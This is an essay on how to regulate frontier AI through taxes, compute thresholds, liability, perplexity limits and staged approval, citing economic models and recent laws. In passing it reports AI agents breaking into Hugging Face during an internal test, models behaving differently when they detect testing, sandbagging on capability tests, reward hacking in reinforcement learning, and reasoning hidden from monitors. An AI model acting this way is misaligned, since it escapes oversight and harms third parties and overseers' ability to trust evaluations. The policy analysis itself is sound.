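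But the multiplier has to account for everything that computing power doesn't measure. In the hacking test, the right multipliers for the two sandboxes would differ by a factor of 20, and an evaluator would have to know that before anything went wrong. Developers would also push for low multipliers. Bayer and Aklin report that the lack of reliable data in the EU system's early years encouraged firms to overstate their emissions, and emissions are far easier to check than the quality of a safeguard.

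Christoph admits that "Compute is not harm" and sees permits as one layer alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. He also lists the problems of deciding which runs count as high-stakes, stopping developers from splitting a run to stay under a threshold, and keeping the monitoring from becoming government surveillance of private research. He answers that bank regulators face similar problems when they require more capital against riskier assets, and that an imperfect price is better than none.

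Almost any carbon price pushes firms towards less harm. This is less certain for AI, because a charge that counts some harms but leaves out larger benefits can do more damage than no charge. Christoph cites a fall of roughly 47% in emissions under the EU emissions trading system as a sign of what a tightened cap can do, but studies attribute much of that fall to other causes.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that liability suits AI better than the kind of tax used for carbon. A tax suits carbon because the contribution of one tonne of carbon dioxide to climate change is fairly clear, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory. With AI, it is hard to say in advance how much a developer's action adds to the risk, but once harm has happened, people can often trace it to a system and the company behind it.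 Under liability, the government would not have to price each unit of computing power, and developers would have a reason to use what they know about their own systems.

The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports Weil. The harm could be traced to one developer, but only because OpenAI came forward. A less open company, or a criminal running a freely available model, might never have been identified. Liability would need rules that make developers keep records and report incidents.

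Weil accepts that courts cannot address some harms, such as political disinformation. Another example would be if Meta published a model, Chinese laboratories learned from it, and OpenAI, hurrying to stay ahead, released something harmful. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable, so Weil thinks open release may need direct regulation. As with carbon emissions, many parties contribute to these harms and no victim can trace their loss to one of them, but these harms have no convenient unit of measurement, as carbon does.

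### Where AI emits actual carbon

AI is itself a source of carbon emissions, because it runs in data centres that get much of their electricity from burning fossil fuels. The International Energy Agency, which Christoph cites, estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and could use more than 945 by 2030, roughly what Japan uses in a year.

Jiang (2026), in *Revisiting the Missed Pigouvian Opportunity of the First Industrial Revolution*, proposes a uniform carbon-based tax on AI and argues that a well-designed one would not deter development. The amounts involved support that claim. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI's 2.5 billion queries a day use around 850,000 kilowatt-hours and release about 350 US tons (some 310 metric tonnes) of carbon dioxide. At $190 a tonne, the tax would be about $59,000 a day, or $22 million a year. Training and longer answers would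 increase the tax, but a large developer could pay many times as much without changing its plans.

The proposal's weakness is that it taxes only AI. A tonne of CO2 from a data centre's power supply does the same damage as a tonne from a cement works, so taxing only one gives up the saving in the two-firm example. A carbon price on all electricity would cover data centres without requiring a definition of AI. In the EU, power stations already need permits for their emissions, so an extra tax on data centres would mostly free up permits for other firms, unless the authorities cancelled them.

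Since 1 July 2026 Virginia has taxed data centres' electricity at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, under a tax that runs for two years. Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026) explains that the tax also covers qualifying power that the centres generate themselves, and that the state refunds anything it collects above $600 million a year. At the average carbon content of American electricity, the rate equals about $30 per tonne of carbon dioxide. But Haner's *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal* points out that centres pay the same rate whatever the source of their power. The tax therefore encourages operators to save electricity but not to switch to cleaner sources.

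The ceiling weakens even the first incentive. Data centres would reach the $600 million ceiling at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and using more electricity beyond that would not increase the industry's total tax bill. Virginia also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment until 2035. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) attributes the deal to lobbying, legislative bargaining and organised public opposition. The tax raises up to $1.2 billion over the two years, but it is a poor example of a Pigouvian tax.

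Ohio's charge matches the harm it targets more closely. When a company plans a data centre, the local utility may have to build power lines and other equipment. If the centre then uses less electricity than expected, the utility can seek to recover the cost from its other customers. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe how Ohio's utilities commission responded with a special tariff that requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 therefore pays for 85. This discourages companies from reserving power they may never need. The utility can take the reserved capacity from the contract and the amount used from the meter.

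The tariff does not stop bills from rising when data centres do use the power. In June 2025 the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect an increase of $27, partly because of demand from data centres. Part of this increase is a loss that passes through prices, like the illustrator's, and a charge meant to correct external costs would not correct it.

Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on electricity could push computing to places with lower taxes, and that a tax limited to AI would be hard to apply. Search engines, for example, produce data that companies later use to train models, so it is unclear whether the electricity they use counts as AI electricity. Virginia avoids that problem by taxing data centres regardless of what they compute.

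## Choosing what to measure

Ohio's charge on data centres fits the harm it targets better than Virginia's does, mainly because of its base, the quantity it charges for. When the base rises and falls with the harm, a firm that lowers its bill also lowers the harm. When it does not, a firm can lower its bill without lowering the harm, however strictly officials enforce the rule.

The five main things an AI regulator could measure are training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), the model's capability in tests, the developer's revenue, the number of tokens it sells, and the harm it does. A token is a word or part of a word, and developers usually bill business customers by the token.

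### Five bases compared

| Base | Can officials measure it? | Does it track risk? | How could a firm game it? | Does a safer developer pay less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from chip and cloud records | Loosely | Train more efficiently, or copy a stronger model | No |
| Tested capability | Partly, and tests wear out | Fairly well, for dangers that someone thought to test | Make the model do badly on the test | Only if it removes the capability |
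| Revenue | Yes, from audited accounts | Hardly at all | Split the company or delay sales | No |
| Tokens sold | Yes, from billing records | Only for harms that grow with use | Bill by the task instead | No |
| Harm done | Only afterwards, and often badly | Completely | Hide accidents | Yes |

The hypothetical hacking test explains the last column. Sealing the sandbox well doesn't change the developer's computing power, test scores or revenue, and the developer sells no tokens either way because the test is internal. Only a charge for harm done gives it a reason to do so.

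Revenue shows whether a developer can afford to comply with a rule better than it shows how dangerous the developer is. A rule based on revenue spares small firms, but it also spares a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing. A charge on tokens sold suits harms that grow with use, such as spam. But a developer would pay as much for a million tokens of translated recipes as for a million tokens of working attack code, and the charge would not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because nobody bought the tokens they used.

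Tested capability tracks danger more closely than anything else officials can measure before harm occurs, but a fixed score threshold goes out of date. Understanding AI, a newsletter, traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020. GPT-3, the best model that year, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. A legal threshold of 85% would have covered no model in 2020, and a few years later it would have covered every leading model without separating the dangerous ones from the rest.

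Models may also notice that they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which some models often reasoned about what a tester wanted. To the researchers' surprise, those models complied with warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Test scores can therefore help rank models, but a legal threshold needs a score that means the same thing in real use.

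Measuring harm done also means deciding which harms count. California's SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, makes developers report serious incidents, but an AI that escapes its developer's control counts only if it causes death or injury. The state said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed the broader bill he vetoed in 2024.

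### The thresholds that lawmakers chose

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York all chose training compute, and the two states added revenue.

| Law | Threshold, as enacted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | General-purpose models, which the law then presumes to carry "systemic risk" |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, counting later rounds of training | "Frontier models" and the developers that train them |
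| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than $500 million of revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies | "Large frontier developers", which have extra duties |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed 2025) | The same two figures as California | The same, from 1 January 2027 |

The number 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a standard laptop would need about three million years to perform that many operations.

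New York's legislature first passed a bill with a different test, which covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on terms that brought it into line with California's SB 53. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, and that California still faces choices in carrying out its law, including which companies to cover.

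All three laws use the threshold to decide who has duties, and those duties do not grow with each further operation. A loose link between compute and risk therefore does less damage than it would under a tax or a system of compute permits. The EU also allows corrections in both directions, since a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing one. These corrections take time and give officials more discretion, but they make the rule less crude.

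### Why compute has become a weaker guide

Compute thresholds, and much of the early writing on them, date from a time when the most capable models were usually the largest. According to Transformer, each new GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before. GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025 by using less compute than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text.

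Training is becoming more efficient, which the research group Epoch AI credits to better software. This would weaken a cap on computing. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A model that needs 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations this year will need 0.8 × 10²⁶ next year, so a developer could then train an equally dangerous model below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

A developer can also stay under the threshold through distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a stronger one. Its model gains some of the stronger model's ability without using all the compute behind it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference. Followers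 also copy efficient methods that the leaders have already proved, train on similar specialised data, and pick up ideas from blog posts and former colleagues.

Developers also use more compute after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. California's threshold counts this compute. But a threshold on training compute excludes the compute a finished model can use to reason at length before it answers or to work as a team of hundreds of agents.

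Anthropic's own figures show how far the link has weakened. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this count includes training after pretraining. A reply to the post notes that the company's largest models may still exceed 10²⁶. If one does, California's law covers Anthropic as a developer, but the law's duties for particular frontier models would not apply to the smaller ones. The EU's lower threshold would still cover any model above 10²⁵ operations.

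Lawmakers could lower the thresholds to keep up, and both the EU and California provide for revisions. But lower thresholds would also cover models from universities and small firms that pose little danger.

Regulators could instead measure what developers use compute for. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes a recommendation from Newsom's government, not yet law, that would let the state cap the compute a company devotes to having AI systems do AI research. The cap would address the worry that AI might build ever stronger successors too fast for anyone to check them, but officials would need to see inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives some of the necessary figures, including how the company divides its compute and how much of its research is done by AI. Anthropic plans to let independent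 evaluators monitor such figures from the inside.

### Acting early or acting precisely

Curl and Rozenshtein, who map the industry from chip makers to end users, give as a general principle that measures further upstream are blunter. The same chip can help train a model that reads X-rays or one that writes malware, and nobody can tell which at the time of sale. A limit on chips restricts both uses, whereas a law against breaking into other people's computers burdens only the people who do it.

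Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, argues on similar grounds against general oversight of AI systems. Stout thinks the danger usually lies in particular capabilities and who has access to them. Developers could check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive capabilities, as banks do with their customers, and the law could ban specific kinds of misuse. Stout also fears that broad oversight would slow the spread of defensive tools. Hugging Face had trouble analysing the attack because the safeguards on the models it used blocked the work, which gives that fear some support.

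One reason to choose a blunt measure, such as advanced chips, is that it can be easier to enforce. A few companies make the most advanced chips, while millions of people can misuse a chatbot. A firm deciding whether to break a rule will weigh the fine by its chance of having to pay it. If inspectors catch 90% of those who break a blunt rule and fine them $10 million, the expected penalty is $9 million. If a more precise rule carries a $100 million fine but officials catch only 1% of offenders, the expected penalty is $1 million, so the blunt rule deters more.

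Another part of the reply is that an upstream rule can apply before anyone gets hurt, which matters most for harms that no later payment could repair. The break-in at Hugging Face also exposes a gap in Stout's approach, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack during an internal test and there was no customer whose identity could be checked.

The two approaches can work together if training compute serves only as a first filter, a role that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts, and tests or inspections closer to the harm decide what each developer must do. But the filter must miss few dangerous models, and Anthropic's figures make that doubtful for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

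### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a base meant to keep up with such changes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence, AI much more capable than people, may exceed human intelligence. Under the plan, described in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI favours measuring progress towards a limit with perplexity alongside other tests.

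Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its loss, also called log-perplexity, is

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 50% in one place and 12.5% in another. Its perplexity is 4, so on average it is as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Lower numbers mean better predictions, so a limit on capability would forbid a developer to go below a certain loss.

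Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for the measure a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On the company's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives the right token rose from 37% at a loss of 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be.

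His uncertainty is the main argument for measuring perplexity. Falling perplexity gives warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test, whereas a test of hacking skill can reveal only hacking skill. Perplexity also reflects gains in efficiency that a compute threshold misses, at least in pretraining. For this reason, a commentator from METR quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks it is much better than compute alone, while doubting that it is exactly the right measure.

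Pachocki admits to four weaknesses:

- Developers use different test texts and different training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out advances after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step.
- Some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how much. As models approach that floor, a small fall in loss will mean a larger jump in ability.

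Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's scores, because the test text is the company's private code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit would be set, who would verify it, or what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

### Kaplan's reply

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

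Kaplan's main evidence compares the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. IT之家 gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 comes almost entirely from work after pretraining. Three Claude models had nearly the same loss, but their scores on a capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. The index is Anthropic's own, but Transformer offers some independent support, as it quotes an analyst at Epoch AI who believes that OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

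Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to move it. A developer near the limit could leave out of its training data much of the kind of text used in the test, so that its model would predict the test badly but keep most of its other skills. Pachocki reports a similar problem that arose without any intent to cheat. The text OpenAI used to train GPT-2 and GPT-3 made their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general ability.

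Kaplan's last objection is that if the law limited only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed scoring system can teach a model to chase points or pursue aims its developers did not intend. Scores on Anthropic's automated measure of misbehaviour, where lower is better, support this worry. They fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, a model with much larger pretraining. Kaplan cautions that the newer models are also better at noticing tests, which may artificially lower their scores. If the pattern is real, though, a limit on loss would steer developers away from the models that behave better.

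Much of this argument applies to a limit on loss alone, whereas Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan wants to combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, evidence on how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor. They still disagree about whether there should be a binding limit on loss at all. If there is one, and developers reach it before any other limit, Kaplan's warning about reinforcement learning applies even to a rule that combines loss with other measurements.

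Kaplan also concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down where people could check it. This supports Pachocki's proposal to keep the first limit in place until developers can monitor such models better. Unlike perplexity by itself, this condition gives safer developers an advantage, because a developer that found a good way to monitor its models could move past the limit.

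### Avoiding a rule without breaking it

Besides gaming the number a rule measures, a firm can change its legal category and stay outside the rule while doing much the same thing. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how firms might do this under the EU AI Act. It uses "avoision" for conduct between avoidance and evasion that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. It cites estimates that bringing a system into line with the Act can cost up to €400,000, or add 17% to development costs, while fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. A firm therefore has reason to escape the Act's duties without openly breaking them.

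A firm could try to avoid the law's scope altogether. The Act defines an AI system as one that runs on machines and acts with some independence. A company could have a human review its software's output, say that the software only gives advice, and argue that the definition no longer fits. But people tend to rely too heavily on advice from AI, so the reviewer might approve nearly everything without reducing the risk. Yew and colleagues compare this with seed producers who responded to the EU's rules on genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals to make crops with similar qualities that the rules did not cover.

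Firms could also aim for a less strictly regulated category. Chrysler designed a small 2001 car to count as a light truck, which put it under less demanding American environmental rules.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence of firms doing any of this under the AI Act, which was still new when they wrote. Their examples from other fields show that avoidance is plausible, but not how common it will be. They also cite American patent cases in which several defendants claimed an exemption for experiments while pursuing profit, and the courts rejected the claim.

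The AI Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. Yew and colleagues compare this with the exemption in international whaling rules under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year in the name of research. A developer might try to claim the Act's exemption for a model like the one OpenAI was testing when its agents attacked Hugging Face, because it never meant to release that model.

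## Choosing between a tax, a cap and prior approval

Once officials have chosen what to measure, they can tax it or cap it. If they knew exactly what each precaution cost and how much harm it prevented, a well-chosen tax and a well-chosen cap would have the same result. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows which does better when officials must act before they know the costs.

### Weitzman's rule

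Officials could regulate how many weeks of safety testing a developer does before releasing a model. They could order ten weeks, which fixes a quantity as a cap on emissions does, or they could set a price by charging the developer $10 million for each week its testing falls short of twenty.

Suppose that at *Q* weeks, officials expect one more week to cost as much as the harm it prevents, an amount *P*. After that point, each further week costs *c* more than the last and prevents *b* less harm. The comparison then runs as follows:

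1. After officials have acted, the developer discovers that every week costs *θ* more than they expected. (If *θ* is negative, it costs less.)
2. Under the order, the developer tests for *Q* weeks anyway.
3. Under a tax of *P* a week, it tests until another week would cost more than the tax it saves, so it stops *θ*/*c* weeks earlier.
4. The skipped weeks would have cost *P* + *θ*/2 each on average, and would have prevented harm worth *P* + *bθ*/(2*c*) each.
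5. Multiplying the difference by the number of skipped weeks gives the gain from using the tax, *θ*²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²).

Officials do not know *θ*, but they may know how far off their cost estimates tend to be. If *σ*² is the average of *θ*², the expected advantage of the tax over the order is

Δ = *σ*²(*c* − *b*) / (2*c*²)

The tax is better when Δ is positive, meaning that marginal costs rise faster than marginal benefits fall (*c* is greater than *b*). A larger *σ*² widens the gap between the two instruments but doesn't change which is better, and if officials know the costs exactly, Δ is zero. Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula because it causes the same expected loss under both instruments.

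In the testing example, let *Q* be 10 weeks, *P* $10 million and *c* $1 million. Costs are equally likely to be $2 million a week higher or lower than expected, so *σ*² is 4. A developer facing the tax tests for 8 weeks if costs are high and 12 if they are low.

| | Benefit falls slowly (*b* = $0.25m) | Benefit falls fast (*b* = $3m) |
|---|---|---|
| High costs: money saved by testing 2 weeks less | $22m | $22m |
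| High costs: extra harm | $20.5m | $26m |
| Low costs: money spent on testing 2 weeks more | $18m | $18m |
| Low costs: harm prevented | $19.5m | $14m |
| Advantage of the tax (Δ) | $1.5m | −$4m |

If the eighth week of testing prevents about as much harm as the twelfth, the developer may as well test more when testing is cheap and less when it is expensive. If the eighth week prevents much more harm than the twelfth, it is better to fix the number of weeks. Carbon resembles the first case. Weitzman (2018) explains in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that five or ten years of emissions are a tiny fraction of the carbon dioxide already in the air, so each tonne cut in that time prevents about the same damage. The theory therefore favours a carbon tax, although the EU chose a cap.

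### What a catastrophic threshold implies

A sudden threshold is an extreme version of the right-hand column. Suppose officials know that ten weeks of testing will reveal a fatal flaw, and that any less will miss it and lead to $200 million of harm. Under the $10 million tax, a developer with high costs stops after eight weeks and misses the flaw. A $12 million tax would keep that developer testing for ten weeks, but a developer with low costs would test for fourteen and spend $40 million on four extra weeks that prevent no harm. An order to test for ten weeks avoids both mistakes. Weitzman's own example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. A price per flight would leave the number uncertain, and too few would be disastrous.

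The argument depends on officials knowing where the threshold is. If it could lie anywhere between zero and twenty weeks with equal probability, each week of testing would cut the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, which is worth $10 million. The benefit of another week would then be constant, so *b* would be zero and the tax would be $2 million better than the order. A regulator who fears a disaster but has no idea where the threshold is therefore has a weaker case for a limit than one who knows.

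Other features of AI do favour limits. The formula assumes that costs and harms vary independently. If the models that are hardest to test are also the most dangerous, a tax leads developers to cut back on testing where it matters most, and Weitzman showed that such a correlation strengthens the case for fixing the quantity. Prices work better when many firms have unrelated costs, because a single price shifts the work to the firms that can do it most cheaply. But the few frontier developers use similar chips and methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together.

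Weitzman also noted that some things are easier to check than to measure. It is hard to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, it would be easier for an inspector to check whether a developer has sealed a sandbox than to calculate the risk that remains.

Officials can also combine the two instruments by attaching a minimum quantity to a tax. This can do at least as well as either alone, since officials could always set the minimum so low that it had no effect. For harms that cross borders, Weitzman (2019) found in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* that each government should still compare its own slopes, provided that the uncertainties in different places are independent.

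### When developer and regulator disagree about the harm

In the testing example, the developer's opinion about the danger makes no difference, because the developer compares the cost of a week with the tax on a week. Its opinion matters a great deal if the government instead charges for the harm itself. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a developer that is more optimistic than its regulator, in a setting where a limited release can show who is right.

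Their model has two periods, a short run and a long run. An invented product shows how it works. In each period, up to 10 million people would pay $10 each to use the product. If it is dangerous, each user causes $100 of harm to other people in each period. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, and the developer thinks 5%. A full release in the short run would settle the question, while a trial with 1.6 million users has a 40% chance of settling it. (In general, the chance is the square root of the share of people who take part.)

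The regulator estimates that the product does $20 of expected harm per user and earns $10. Releasing it to everyone at once would lose $100 million in the short run. In the long run, the regulator would know whether it was safe, and an 80% chance of earning $100 million is worth $80 million, leaving an expected loss of $20 million. The 1.6 million-user trial would lose $16 million in the short run but has a 40% chance of leading to the same $80 million long-run gain. Its expected net gain is therefore $16 million, the most that a trial of any size can achieve.

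If the government taxes the harm that actually occurs, a developer that also puts the danger at 20% would expect to pay $20 per user, so it would make the same calculation as the regulator and choose the same trial. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the two sides agree on the danger. But the developer that puts the danger at 5% expects to pay only $5 per user, and releases the product to everyone.

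The government could instead charge for expected harm in advance, using its own estimate of $20 per user. Full release would then be unprofitable, but the trial would still be too large. Each trial user costs the developer $10, which it accepts in return for a chance to earn money later. Because it is 95% sure that the product is safe, it values that chance more highly than the regulator does and runs a trial with about 2.3 million people. A tax of about $21.90 per user would reduce the trial to 1.6 million. The correct tax would be $20 for a developer who shared the regulator's view and $22.50 for one who saw no danger at all. The regulator cannot observe what a developer believes, and any developer it asks has a reason to claim to be worried in order to pay the lower rate.

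Two-stage approval avoids the problem. The regulator allows a trial with at most 1.6 million users, then approves full release if the results show that the product is safe and refuses otherwise. Every developer at least as optimistic as the regulator wants that many users or more, so they all stop at the limit. A tax can copy this result only if it takes all of a developer's revenue whenever the number of users differs from the regulator's target, which in effect makes it a limit.

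Developers sometimes limit releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. In their model, an unregulated developer may also run a trial, but on more people than is best for society.

### What the approval result depends on

The regulator must know roughly what the product is worth and how quickly a trial becomes informative, or it will choose the wrong number of users. It must also be able to read the trial's results, which the model assumes everyone can see.

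The result also depends on using the regulator's beliefs to value every outcome. If the developer in the example were right and the chance of danger were only 5%, immediate release to everyone would be worth $145 million, and the trial followed by approval only $46 million. With these numbers, approval beats the tax on actual harm only if the true chance of danger is above 16%. Guerreiro and colleagues treat the disagreement as an honest difference of opinion and assume that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator. They concede that taxes on actual harm do well if developers know much more than the regulator about the risks and the disagreement is small.

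The value of a trial comes from being able to stop afterwards. If nobody can reverse a release, the best policy in the economic model is to allow any product whose value exceeds its expected harm and forbid the rest. A company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back weights it has published.

The model also assumes that harm grows with the number of users, and therefore that a small trial does little damage. That is plausible for fraud or political misinformation, but one user may be enough to start an epidemic. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when the product had no users.

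### Why other models reach different answers

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that taxes and liability often work better than restrictions imposed in advance. In the model, two technologies compete, and people learn whether one is harmful only by using it. Suppose the first version of a technology is worth $10 and does $15 of harm, while an improved version would be worth $20 and do the same harm. Society should reject the first version and use the second, for a net gain of $5. A $15 tax would rule out only the first version, while a ban would rule out both and leave nobody with a reason to work on the improvement.

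Gans ranks a tax above a ban on use, and a ban on use above a ban on research. Liability often does better than the tax, because the tax he considers applies only to a technology already known to be harmful, while liability also makes users of an untested rival technology account for damages they might owe. This advantage remains even if damages are capped at what the technology earns. But Gans assumes that everyone has the same estimate of the danger. A firm that underestimates the danger will also underestimate the damages it might owe, which is the failure Guerreiro and colleagues describe.

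Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a third answer in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), which supports delaying adoption. As Guerreiro and colleagues summarise it, people learn about the risk of disaster as time passes, whether or not they use the technology. If one period of waiting revealed for free whether the invented product was dangerous, waiting would be worth $80 million by the regulator's estimate, five times as much as the trial. If waiting revealed nothing, it would be worth nothing and the trial would be better.

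*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a regulator who does not know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. The policy with the best result in the worst case charges a fixed fee, adds no further charge on research up to a set level, and requires research to stop there. The paper compares this policy to a regulatory sandbox, in which firms try out new products under supervision. More than 50 jurisdictions had set up sandboxes for financial technology by 2020, and the EU AI Act requires member states to create them for AI.

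The hard stop guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose research proceeds in stages, each worth $10 million to the developer. If the technology is dangerous, the first stage would cost the developer $50 million and everyone else $150 million, and both sums double with each stage. The developer starts with a 15% estimate of the danger and halves it after each stage in which nothing goes wrong. Its expected loss is $7.5 million at every stage, which is less than its gain, so it continues even if the government charges $2 million a stage. But the expected loss to society, including the developer, is $30 million a stage. The developer is right to become more optimistic, but its estimate of the danger falls only as fast as the potential damage grows, so the expected loss never shrinks.

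A tax of $7.5 million a stage would stop this developer, but to calculate that rate, the regulator would need to know how much the developer stood to gain and lose. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that under many policies without a hard limit, including a tax at a constant rate, some pattern of learning makes the outcome arbitrarily bad. A fixed limit could hold back a safe technology forever, so they let it move, but say it should respond only to what the regulator itself has learned, not to the developer's growing confidence.

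| Model | Beliefs about the danger | Source of new evidence | Can society go back? | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Developer is more optimistic, and the regulator cannot tell by how much | A limited release, with results everyone sees | Yes | Limited release, then approval |
| Gans | Everyone agrees | Use of the technology | Yes | Often liability, otherwise a tax |
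| Acemoglu and Lensman | Everyone sees the same evidence | The passage of time | With difficulty | Delay |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Developer learns in private | Unknown to the regulator | No | Free research up to a limit that can move |

These assumptions suit different harms. Computer break-ins are common enough for developers and regulators to agree on a rough estimate of the risk, and a developer can usually undo the decision that led to one, so Gans's case for charging afterwards is strong for break-ins. Informed people disagree far more about the risk of extinction, and a trial that ends without incident is little evidence about a disaster that might come later. Koh and Sanguanmoo's policy suits that case better, because they designed it for rare, extreme harms. But planning for the worst case means giving up benefits if the worst does not happen, and the limit can move only if the regulator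 can learn for itself.

### The practical case for taxing AI

Taxes have uses that these models leave out. Faivre and Cen give three reasons for taxing AI: to correct harmful behaviour, to share gains and costs more fairly, and to pay for oversight.

A corrective tax can work even when companies pass it on to customers. If a tax raises the price of an AI service from $10 to $12, the developer may lose nothing on each sale, but some customers will use the service less.

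Faivre and Cen think a tax is a poor fit for some harms. A charge for each act of discrimination would suggest that a company may discriminate if it can afford to, and they make the same objection about privacy. Measuring the harm more accurately would not remove this objection. They also worry that a company might pay the tax and go on causing irreversible damage. For very large models whose harms are too diffuse to trace, they suggest taxing unusually high profits instead. Such a tax would raise money from the companies that gain most but, like a charge on revenue, would not reward companies for taking care.

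Taxes are also easier to set up than most new kinds of regulation. Governments already have tax collectors, auditors and records of what companies earn, and companies already employ accountants. In the United States, Congress can pass tax bills through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need more votes to overcome a filibuster. But Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies could lobby for exemptions that shift the cost to smaller firms. They cite evidence that companies that lobby pay lower effective tax rates.

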